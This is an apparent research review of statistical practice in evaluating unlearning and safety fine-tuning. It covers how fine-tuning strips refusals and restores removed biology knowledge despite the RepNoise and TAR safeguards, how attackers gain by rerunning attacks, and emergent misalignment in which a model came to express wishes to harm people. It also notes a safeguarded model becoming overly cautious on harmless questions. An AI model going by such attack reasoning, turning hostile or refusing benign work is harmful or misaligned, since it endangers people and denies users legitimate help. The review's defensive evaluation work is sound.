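The repeated runs are still useful, because a small spread around a large gain rules out a lucky seed as the explanation within the set-up tested. Anyone who doubts CLReg's gain of 0.100 on the 3B model has to point to something systematic, such as the target model or the tuning of SimNPO, and others can test those objections. CLReg also improved SimNPO's score in every comparison at its chosen settings on TOFU, across three model sizes and, for the 3B model, three sets of runs, though the size of the gain varied widely, from 0.039 to 0.103.

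## Repeated runs of safety fine-tuning and of safeguards against fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but these refusals can weaken when someone later fine-tunes the model for another task, even on harmless data. Researchers studying this problem, like those studying unlearning, briefly train an existing model further and then report a score, usually from a single run. A few groups have repeated such runs, and some conclusions held up much better than others.

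### Scoring one model again or training a new one

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two harmless sets of instructions and answers. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints. A control experiment added 50 more. They gave the models 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark with ten requests in each of 44 categories. The harmfulness score is the share of requests the model fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

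They measured two sources of variation separately. To see how repeatable the scoring is, they ran the benchmark five times on a single fine-tuned model, sampling new answers each time. The scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones, enough for a lucky or unlucky run to change a researcher's conclusion. To see how much the training seed matters, they compared the five models that differed only in their seeds. Any difference between those five comes from training alone if decoding is greedy, but from both training and sampling if answers are sampled.

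The scores varied most for Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. The sampling error at these scores is about 2 points, so the gap is more than four times as large. This comparison slightly overstates the certainty of a seed effect, because it uses the lowest and highest scores from the most variable combination of model, dataset and epoch. If every score had a standard deviation of 2 points, the widest of 20 ranges, each covering five scores, would reach 9 points about one time in five.

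But 2 points is too high an estimate of the noise in this experiment, because it includes variation from the choice of requests, and all five models answered the same ones. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gives a rough idea of the noise from sampled answers alone. In that paper, judging each prompt from one answer misclassified 7.6% of prompts. On 440 requests that would be about 33 errors. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the total would typically be off by about 6 requests, or 1.3 points. If Fraser and colleagues' models were similar, sampling alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of 9 points, and most of the gap probably comes from retraining.

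The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average when they sampled answers than under greedy decoding, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who tested a model from only one seed might have found the opposite.

### Which conclusions about fine-tuning held up

Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four combinations, so the direction of the effect survived, but its size depended on the seed. In a control experiment, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Harmfulness ended up much lower than with the human-written answers, so the new content seems to matter more than the act of fine-tuning.

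(One detail makes the size of the rise harder to interpret. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions without that training. If those were the versions used, part of the rise may come from models learning to answer questions at all.)

The effect isn't universal. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca with five seeds through OpenAI's service, and the model became less harmful on average, though the results varied widely. OpenAI's log for the job shows a safety check after training, and there may be other protections that outsiders can't see.

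Results were also less uniform in a follow-up with more open models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets, with four combinations of settings each, and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, only Llama-3.2-1B was still more harmful on average than at the start. The two 8-billion-parameter models were back to about their original level, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had started out quite harmful, had become safer.

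These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because the smallest Llama got worse in both studies and the main judges differed. They also show that the choice of judge can matter as much as the seed. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge labeled many of these replies unsafe. A new seed wouldn't reveal that error, since the judge would make it every time. The error bands in this study show the spread over settings, not seeds.

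Two seeds are enough when the effect is very large. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on 100 harmless examples. They used two datasets and three versions of each model, two of which had extra safety training. In all 12 combinations, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by at least 56 percentage points. The main tables give only averages over two seeds, but no plausible seed effect could reverse an increase this large.

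The same averages are much less useful for finer comparisons. Guo and colleagues tested whether a model stays safer when the harmless examples are those that conflict least with its safety training. It did in five of six comparisons, but in the sixth it was 7 points less safe than with random examples. Without a spread, we can't tell whether this is a real exception. Two of the paper's tables appear to report the same training on 100 random examples, and their results differ by up to 3.8 points, so noise of several points seems possible.

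### A finding that depended on the seed

A different kind of damage from fine-tuning is much less consistent. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o only to write insecure code and reported that it became broadly hostile, for example by expressing a wish to harm people. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open models, with two seeds each. To separate it from the general effects of fine-tuning, they trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and compared how well aligned the two copies' answers were on a scale from 0 to 10.

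The table shows how much lower the insecure-code model scored, for the five models where the difference was statistically significant with at least one seed. An asterisk marks a significant result.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

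The study would have found the effect in two of the 12 models with only the first seed and in five with only the second. Schreiber and Goldstein count the effect as consistent only in the two models where it appears with both seeds.

Counting only which models pass the significance threshold exaggerates the difference between seeds. Llama-3.1-70B fails with a difference of 0.99 while Qwen3-235B passes with 1.02, and all five models scored lower after fine-tuning on insecure code with both seeds. As with TOFU's forget quality, a significance threshold can make a moderate change look like a reversal. The size of the effect is also unstable, since the difference doubled for Llama and tripled for the smallest Qwen model. The original finding about GPT-4o held up, but a claim that insecure code has this effect on language models in general would not have.

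### Rerunning the tests of two safeguards

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals or restore knowledge the developer tried to remove. Some researchers have therefore designed safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers look like random noise. TAR (tamper attack resistance) first suppresses hazardous knowledge in a similar way, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The main tests of TAR use WMDP's questions, so they also measure whether unlearning lasts.

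*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated published tests of both safeguards five times each with new seeds. It used the protected models the developers had released and, at first, the developers' own code.

The original RepNoise test involved no randomness, because its code presented the training examples in a fixed order and the model answered with greedy decoding. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published numbers with this setup. When they shuffled the examples over five runs, the published numbers fell within the range of results, but in several tests the worst run made the model almost as harmful as the same attack made an unprotected one.

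TAR's results followed the same pattern. Before the attacks, the protected model did no better than guessing on WMDP's biology questions. The developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. These results were within the range of the reruns, but each attack succeeded at least once in five tries, bringing accuracy close to the original model's.

The published numbers were reproducible, but the conclusion that the safeguards hold was not, because the fixed seed showed only one favorable result from a wide range of outcomes. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works partly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. This would help explain why chance matters so much, since some runs would recover from a bad start and others would not.

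The results also depended on non-random choices, including the training code and the prompt format. The attacks worked better and more consistently when the team replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library, so the original tests had overstated how well the safeguards worked. An early version of the TAR model seemed to lack the relevant knowledge when it received biology questions in the benchmark's standard format, but it did much better than guessing when the team put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it had become overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

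These reruns varied the seed of the attack but not of the protective training, because Qi and colleagues worked with released models. Unlearning studies that use a shared target model have the same gap. Rerunning RepNoise or TAR with a new seed might produce a protected model that is easier or harder to break than the released one.

### Average results and worst results

Suppose a thousand companies each fine-tune the same open model once on their own harmless data. Some of the resulting models will be more harmful than others, but nobody is trying to get a harmful one, so the average over seeds is the right figure for estimating the total harm.

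An attacker's situation is different, because an attacker can fine-tune the model several times, test each result and keep the most harmful one. If each attempt breaks the safeguard with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

This is the formula for leak@k, with training runs in place of sampled answers. A safeguard that fails in 30% of runs fails at least once in five runs with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. Reporting its average performance, that it holds 70% of the time, would be accurate but would make it sound much better.

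| Failure rate per run | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The table also shows that a few successful tests prove little. A safeguard with a 30% failure rate would pass three tests in a row about one time in three. Even five passes in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

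Averaging over different kinds of attack can hide a failure in the same way. TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported the average in their main table. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 were variations of fine-tuning on the same dataset, and only two used a common, less compute-intensive kind of fine-tuning, which largely broke the safeguard. If, hypothetically, 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 28%, which looks like a success, but an attacker who can choose the method would get 65%.

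A worst-case result means little without the number of runs, because the worst of 40 runs will usually look worse than the worst of five, even for the same safeguard. Its meaning also depends on whether the evaluator repeated the fine-tuning or only the scoring. An attacker who gets a harmful model from just one of five fine-tuning runs can use that model, but gains nothing if one of five scorings of the same model gives an unusually high harmfulness score. It therefore makes sense to average the repeated scorings of each model before taking the worst model.

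### Whether a breakable safeguard is still useful

Qi and colleagues caution that safeguards like these may still make attacks more expensive in some cases. By the formula above, an attacker whose attempts succeed with probability 0.3 needs 1/0.3, or about 3.3, attempts on average. A safeguard that always fails eventually could therefore still triple the cost of training, although that isn't much of a barrier when each attempt is cheap. Qi and colleagues compare this with the ratings for home safes, one of which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Such a claim is limited but useful because it specifies what kind of attack the protection covers.

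*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how many training steps models took to relearn WMDP's biology questions after various kinds of unlearning and protection. Rosati had also led the development of RepNoise, one of the methods tested. At all but the slowest of five training speeds, existing methods such as RMU, NPO, RepNoise and TAR lost most of their effect. TAR held out for two to three times as many steps as RMU, which wasn't designed to resist fine-tuning, while RepNoise lasted about as long as RMU. On this evidence, TAR adds modest protection against fine-tuning and RepNoise adds little.

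The team reports a spread for these counts, and in one case it changes how to read the average. At one training speed, a version of GradDiff held out for 223 ± 248 steps. The standard deviation is larger than the mean, so the runs must have varied widely. Three runs would give these figures if one reached the test's limit of 510 steps and the other two lasted about 80. GradDiff's mean makes it look more durable than TAR, which held out for 126 ± 20 steps, but an attacker would probably have got past GradDiff quickly within two tries.

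The difference between ordinary use and deliberate attack also appears across groups of models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, it tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without reducing its general ability by more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model's worst case scored above 0.74.

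One safeguard, CRL, reduced average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning. Under deliberate attack, average harmfulness was 0.85 with or without CRL, and the worst case was 0.87 with it and 0.88 without it. CRL might therefore be worthwhile for a developer worried about careless users, but not for one worried about attackers. Another safeguard, TAR, lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the model it protected scored 0.18 on a general knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model.

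Some safeguards also did better against weaker attacks. With well-chosen settings, one called Booster cut the harmfulness of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack was short and used little harmful data, but it was largely ineffective against the full-strength attack.

### Whether practice has improved

Researchers have started to repeat their runs more often, but not consistently. The table covers several tests from 2026, again a convenience sample.

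- *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compares its own method with recent defenses against harmful examples mixed into fine-tuning data.
- *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) rescales some of a model's weights to make it refuse more attacks.
- *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compares two defenses and a combination of them.

| Study | What was repeated | Runs | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|
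| Schreiber and Goldstein | Fine-tuning, new seed | 2 | Result for each seed |
| Guo and colleagues | Fine-tuning, new seed | 2 | Average |
| *Beyond Average Safety* | Fine-tuning, new seed | 3 | Mean and standard deviation |
| *From Detection to Refusal* | Attack prompts and answers, same model | 5 | Mean and standard deviation |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Fine-tuning, new settings | 4 | Mean and standard deviation |
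| Hossain and colleagues | Attack, new settings | 40 per attack | Worst case and average |
| *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* | Nothing | 1 | Single result |

Most of these papers report more than a single number, which is an improvement on the usual unlearning table, but they don't always repeat the step their claim depends on. *Beyond Average Safety* retrains with new seeds, which is the right step to repeat for a defense against fine-tuning. Still, if a defense failed in 30% of runs, three runs would show no failures about a third of the time, and a mean with a standard deviation doesn't show the worst result.

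*From Detection to Refusal* took its main results from one run per model, then repeated the attack and the sampling of answers five times on six models. The standard deviation was at most 4.8 points, far smaller than the gains. With 100 prompts, sampling error alone can reach 5 points, so this spread is about what one would expect. The repeats rule out a lucky set of answers as the explanation for the gains, but they didn't include further fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the protection would survive it.

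*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* tested each defense in a single run on only ten harmful prompts, without a fixed seed. The model refused five of the ten prompts with one defense and two with the combination. The paper states that this difference isn't statistically significant, and Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.35. The paper reports this limitation more openly than many papers with larger tests do, but the comparison still doesn't show which defense to use.

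Searching over settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, is probably the most demanding of these tests for a safeguard, because the attacker gets many chances. But it doesn't replace repeated seeds, because when one of 40 trials succeeds, it's impossible to tell from the search alone whether the settings were good or the seed was lucky. An attacker may not care, but a developer who wants to fix the weakness needs to know. Hossain and colleagues say the field is in a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. They cite a review that found developers often report resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in outside tests was several hundred.

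Readers can compare worst cases when a paper reports every run. In Tang and Khanna's relearning test, the worst of three runs with CLReg was better than the best of three without it, which supports a claim of durability more strongly than the average difference does. But every run used the same attack, and an attacker who tried other settings might be more successful.

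## How many runs to do and what to report

Experimenters should settle on their claim before they decide what to repeat, because the claim determines which sources of randomness to vary and which result to report. They should report the worst run if the claim is about attackers and the average if it is about ordinary users.

### Start from the claim

| Claim | What to repeat | What to report |
|---|---|---|
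| This released model has forgotten the data | Questions, sampled answers | Score with an interval over questions |
| Method A beats method B (direction) | Target model and unlearning run, for both methods | Difference in means with an interval |
| A ranks first of eight (order) | The same, for all eight methods | Groups of methods that the runs can't separate |
| A gains 0.10 over B (size) | The same, plus the tuning and the retrained reference | Interval for the gain |
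| What A removed stays removed under attack (worst case) | Unlearning run and attack, with new settings as well as new seeds | Worst run and the number of runs |

The first claim is about one model, and the others are about procedures. For claims about procedures, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends varying as many sources of chance as possible in every run. Its experiments varied one source at a time, 200 times each, on five ordinary machine-learning tasks. The choice of training and test examples generally produced the most variance. The initial weights and the order of the data each produced less than half as much. Repeating the search for good settings produced about as much variance as changing the initial weights.

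Their case for varying everything at once rests on a formula. If k runs share some fixed choice, their scores are correlated, and

variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV,

where V is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation. The second term doesn't shrink as k grows, which is also why repeated unlearning from a single target model has limited value. Even on the most favorable task, 100 runs that changed only the initial weights were worth about as much as two fully independent runs. Varying everything except the tuning did much better at no extra cost. Repeating the tuning as well took 1,070 hours instead of 21.

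Settings and datasets can matter more than seeds. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) ranked seven algorithms for finding unusual data points. The seed hardly affected the ranking, but the settings and the choice of datasets affected it a lot. For any given competitive algorithm, trying at most eight random benchmark set-ups was enough to find one where it came first. These are mostly simple, classical algorithms, so the finding about seeds may not carry over to unlearning, where a new seed can break a model. The study is still a good reason not to use all the available runs for testing seeds.

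### The sample-size rule

Suppose two methods have the same seed spread, a standard deviation of s, and an experimenter runs each one N times independently. The difference between their averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/N). At the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations to count as significant. For a true difference δ to pass that test 80% of the time, it has to be 0.84 standard deviations larger still, or 2.80 in all. Setting δ = 2.80 × s√(2/N) and solving for N gives

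N = 2 × 2.80² × (s/δ)² ≈ 16 (s/δ)².

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general version of this formula for the number of questions in a test. Here we use runs instead of questions.

If s is 0.03 and the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.05, N is 16 × (0.03/0.05)², or about six runs of each method. That is slightly too few, because the experimenter has to estimate s from the same runs, and the t-test uses a higher threshold to account for this. With six runs of each method, the experimenter would detect the difference about 74% of the time, and with seven, about 82%. The next table includes this correction.

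| Smallest difference worth detecting, if s = 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of each method | 3 | 7 | 17 | 37 | 143 |

Confirming a small gap therefore takes many runs. In Block and colleagues' runs on TOFU's 10% split, the distance D from the retrained reference had a standard deviation of about 0.036 for SimNPO and 0.013 for NPO, and the averages differed by 0.015. Detecting a true difference of that size would take more than 50 runs of each method, and they had five. (When the spreads differ, s² is the average of the two variances.)

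The rule relies on an estimate of s, and because N depends on the square of s, errors in that estimate are magnified. With five pilot runs, the right number of runs could be anywhere from about a third of the calculated number to more than eight times it. It is still worth fixing the number in advance, because an experimenter who keeps adding runs until the result is significant will find false differences much more than 5% of the time.

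Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability that one run of method A beats one run of method B. They suggest calling A better if the lower end of a 95% interval for this probability is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. Detecting a true probability of 0.75 takes 29 runs of each method if the experimenter accepts a 5% risk of missing it, or 17 with a 20% risk. In their simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of real improvements, while this test, with 50 runs, missed about 30%. In Block and colleagues' runs, SimNPO's D was smaller than NPO's for four of the five seeds, a rate of 0.8. Resampling the five pairs gives an interval from 0.4 to 1.0, so the comparison is inconclusive.

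A method that is clearly better on average can still lose in a single rerun. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained six methods for estimating uncertainty on 50 random samples of training data. With 50 examples per sample, one method had an average error of 0.192 and another 0.206, and the first was almost certainly better on average. But the standard deviations were 0.015 and 0.017. If both methods were trained once more on fresh samples, the better one would have the lower error only about 73% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. One failed rerun is therefore weak evidence against a well-replicated result.

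### What pairing saves

If two methods start from the same target models, subtracting their scores target by target cancels the variation that both methods share. With a correlation r between the two methods' scores across targets, the rule becomes

N ≈ 16 (1 − r)(s/δ)²,

where N is now the number of shared targets. The table applies it, again with a small-sample correction, to the example with s = 0.03 and δ = 0.05.

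| Design | Target models to train | Unlearning runs in all |
|---|---|---|
| Separate targets for each method | 14 | 14 |
| Shared targets, r = 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Shared targets, r = 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Shared targets, r = 0.8 | 4 | 8 |

Most of the saving is in training, because each target serves both methods. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing whenever possible and say it does no harm even when it doesn't help. With so few runs that isn't quite true. At r = 0, pairing takes two more unlearning runs than separate targets do, because the test has less information about the spread. (Their appendix also overstates the benefit by adding the two methods' standard deviations where it should add their variances.)

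Runs of two methods have a common starting point if they share a target model, but sharing only a seed number is not enough to pair them. If the methods use random numbers differently, the same unlearning seed produces unrelated events, and in Tang and Khanna's relearning test, pairing by seed made the differences more variable.

### Separating methods from seeds

An audit from another field shows how to check whether a score can distinguish between methods. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's internal activations into simpler features, and researchers compare them on a suite of benchmark scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of one design with three seeds each and scored every run at nine points during training, which gave 108 values for each of 34 scores. He then divided each score's variance into differences between variants,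 differences between seeds of the same variant, and changes from one checkpoint to the next.

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing accuracy, 113 datasets, one feature | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| SCR, 20 features | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| Probing accuracy, 5 datasets, one feature | 5% | 71% | 24% |

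(RAVEL disentangle measures whether editing features changes one fact without disturbing others, and SCR measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier.)

Even four equally good variants will differ somewhat by chance. In Chanin's simulations of pure noise, the share of variation attributed to the variant exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so he used 20% as the threshold for a reliable difference. Seven of the 34 scores passed it. For nine of the 34, the top variant was different for each training seed.

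The simulation is too lenient in treating the nine checkpoints of a run as independent. They share a seed, so a lucky run tends to score well at all nine. Averaging three seeds leaves a third of the seed variance in each variant's average. For SCR in the table, that is 68%/3, or 23%, which is more than the 15% between variants. A standard F-test divides three times the variant's share of the variance by the seed's share. For RAVEL disentangle, the result is about 2.9, and chance alone would produce a ratio that large about one time in ten. The other six scores that passed still look sound.

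An unlearning study could use the same design, with methods in place of variants and target models in place of training seeds. Running every method on every target could improve the design, because the analysis could then separate how hard a target is for all methods from how hard it is for one method in particular. Comparing methods on the same targets cancels only the first kind of difficulty. Saving more checkpoints wouldn't make up for having too few targets.

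Chanin also measured scoring noise separately, by scoring a single autoencoder five times. From this he derived the smallest reliable difference between two autoencoders scored once each, about 3.9 standard deviations. Averaging three scorings of each lowers it to 2.3 standard deviations and averaging five lowers it to 1.5. (The paper prints 1.6 and 1.0, but its own formula gives the larger figures.)

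### Intervals that cover both runs and questions

Deep reinforcement learning studies usually report three to ten runs. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five game-playing algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that the published scores, based on 5 to 20 runs, were often far from the long-run values, and that one algorithm that had looked worse than another was probably better. They recommend bootstrap intervals computed by resampling the runs within each game.

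Miller treats the questions as the random sample instead. He notes that questions often come in related groups, as TOFU's do, with 20 about each author. On one reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. If the correlation between TOFU scores for the same author were only 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the standard error 1.7 times as large.

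The two approaches can be combined in one bootstrap, although neither paper describes this version:

1. Draw target models at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the experiment. Keep both methods' results for each target together.
2. Draw whole authors in the same way, and use the same draw for every model.
3. Compute each drawn model's score on the drawn questions, average over the models, and take the difference between the methods.
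4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

Each resample has to use the same draw of authors for every model, because every model answered the same questions. If the 400 questions happen to suit one method, more runs won't correct that. Suppose each method has seven separate runs with s = 0.03, so the difference between methods has a standard error of 0.016 from the runs. Suppose the choice of questions contributes a separate standard error of 0.014. Resampling only the runs gives an interval of about ± 0.031, while resampling both gives ± 0.042. The narrower interval is correct if the claim covers only those 400 questions.

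Researchers also need to plan how many questions to use. Miller calculates that a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. The figure should be 727, because his example understates how much pairing reduces the number needed. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions, enough to detect a difference of about 4 points under the same assumptions.

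Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. For three runs of one method, a bootstrap over runs gives a half-width of roughly 0.9s, against 2.5s from the t formula, where s is the standard deviation across runs. Agarwal and colleagues pooled results over 26 games and still found that their intervals were too narrow with three runs, though reliable from about ten. A single TOFU split has no comparable set of tasks to pool, so with fewer than ten target models the t formula is safer for the variation between runs.

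The interquartile mean discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is more stable than a median and less sensitive to outliers than a mean. In unlearning, however, the outlier may be the model that still outputs the private data, so the interquartile mean is a poor choice for security claims.

### Comparing many methods

If eight methods were all equally good, testing each of the 28 pairs at the 5% level would still produce 1.4 false differences on average. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This makes the tests stricter, so they need more runs:

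| Comparisons | Rule | Runs of each method, if s = 0.03 and δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 16 (s/δ)² | 6 |
| A new method against seven baselines | 25 (s/δ)² | 9 |
| All 28 pairs | 31 (s/δ)² | 12 |

These figures leave out the small-sample correction, which matters more at stricter significance levels. K-Bench uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is less strict but limits the share of false findings among the significant ones rather than the chance of any false finding.

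A full ranking usually takes too many runs to be worthwhile. If two neighboring methods differ by 0.01 and s is 0.03, separating them takes more than 140 runs of each, even without a correction. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend highlighting every method that is indistinguishable from the best one given the data. In an unlearning table, that would mean bolding several entries in a column instead of one.

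### Two reporting standards

Both lists below are recommendations, not an established standard. The last column shows what supports each item. "Reasoning" means the item follows from how the scores or attacks work, not from a published guideline.

**A minimum for any paper that claims one method beats another**

| Recommendation | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Train five target models and run every method once on each | One target may suit one method, and more unlearning runs can't correct that | Lanyon and colleagues for several targets; the number five is a judgment |
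| Rerun the baselines on the same targets with the same code | A copied score includes differences in how it was measured | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Give every method the same tuning budget and list the settings tried | Settings can change a ranking more than seeds do | Klüttermann and colleagues |
| Use new targets and seeds for the final runs | The best of many noisy trials looks too good | Reasoning |
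| Print D, and which way the model deviates, beside forget quality | The p-value depends on the number of questions | Reasoning |
| Release the score of every run | Readers can spot failures and compute their own intervals | Agarwal and colleagues |
| For security claims, show the worst run and the number of runs | An attacker can try several times and keep the best result | Reasoning |
| List the GPU model and number, software versions and exact code | These can change results even when the seed is fixed | Bouthillier and colleagues |

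In the example above, five shared targets are enough to detect a difference of 0.05 if the methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Publishing the seed doesn't replace any of these items. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a fixed seed doesn't show whether a method works with other seeds, and may favor some methods over others.

Papers should also define their error bars. According to an author checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), they should state which sources of variation the bars include and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error, and they should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. For example, GradDiff's forget quality over Block and colleagues' five runs would be 0.065 ± 0.144, which extends below zero even though forget quality is a p-value and can't be negative.

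**A fuller standard for benchmarks and for claims about the size of a gain**

| Recommendation | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the number of targets from a pilot and the sample-size rule | Five may be far too few for a small gain | Miller; Bouthillier and colleagues |
| Unlearn at least twice from each target | This separates training variation from unlearning variation | Lanyon and colleagues |
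| Train at least three retrained references | One reference can't show how much retrained models differ | Reasoning; Cho and colleagues used three |
| Draw several forget sets at random | A result may hold only for the standard 20 authors | Bouthillier and colleagues; Klüttermann and colleagues |
| Repeat the tuning from the beginning | The search itself involves luck | Bouthillier and colleagues |
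| Repeat the comparison on other data and model sizes | Rankings can reverse | Zhan and colleagues for data |
| Give every safeguard the same stated attack budget | The worst of 40 attacks usually looks worse than the worst of five | Reasoning |

Several retrained reference models would give forget quality the baseline it lacks. Three references give three pairwise distances D, which show how far apart two retrained models usually are. If an unlearned model's distances from the references fall in the same range, its truth ratios are about as close to those of a retrained model as the test can show. A smaller D would then mean only that the model more closely resembles one particular reference.

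### The cost objection

Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 GPU days, so they looked for statistics that work with few runs. Unlearning on TOFU takes much less compute. Lanyon and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter target model in about ten minutes, and Yang and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for an NPO run on a model of that size.

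If every method takes as long as NPO, the 40 runs needed to test eight methods on five targets would take a little over 13 hours, plus less than an hour to train the targets. The settings that Dorna and colleagues list for their comparison come to about 200 tuning trials, which would take 66 hours at the same speed. The minimum number of runs would therefore add about a fifth to the tuning time. A team with a fixed compute budget could make room for them by trying 22 settings per method instead of 27.

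The objection is much stronger for large models, since even the four-stage training of a 14-billion-parameter model took a day. For these models, a team could reasonably start by comparing all the methods and baselines on a small model, with several targets, and writing down which method it expects to win on the large model and by how much. It would then run that method and the strongest baseline about three times each on the large model, tuning both equally. If the gap is large and close to the prediction, a lucky seed on the large model is unlikely to explain it.

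This design leaves several things unknown:

- **The spread on the large model.** Three runs are too few to measure it, and the small model's spread can't stand in for it.
- **Rare failures.** Three runs can easily miss them.
- **The order of similar methods.** In K-Bench, a different method came first on each of three base models. Zhan and colleagues found that even a nearly certain ranking could reverse when the amount of training data changed.
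- **Methods that work only at scale.** A method that does badly on the small model never reaches the second step.

Chanin's audit had the same gap. He used three seeds for the training runs that took about three hours each, but only one for those that took about 12 hours. He argues that one seed was broadly enough for the longer runs because the autoencoders in that group were deliberately very different from one another. An unlearning team could make the same argument for a method that leaves a large model working where the baseline breaks it, but not for a gain of 0.02.
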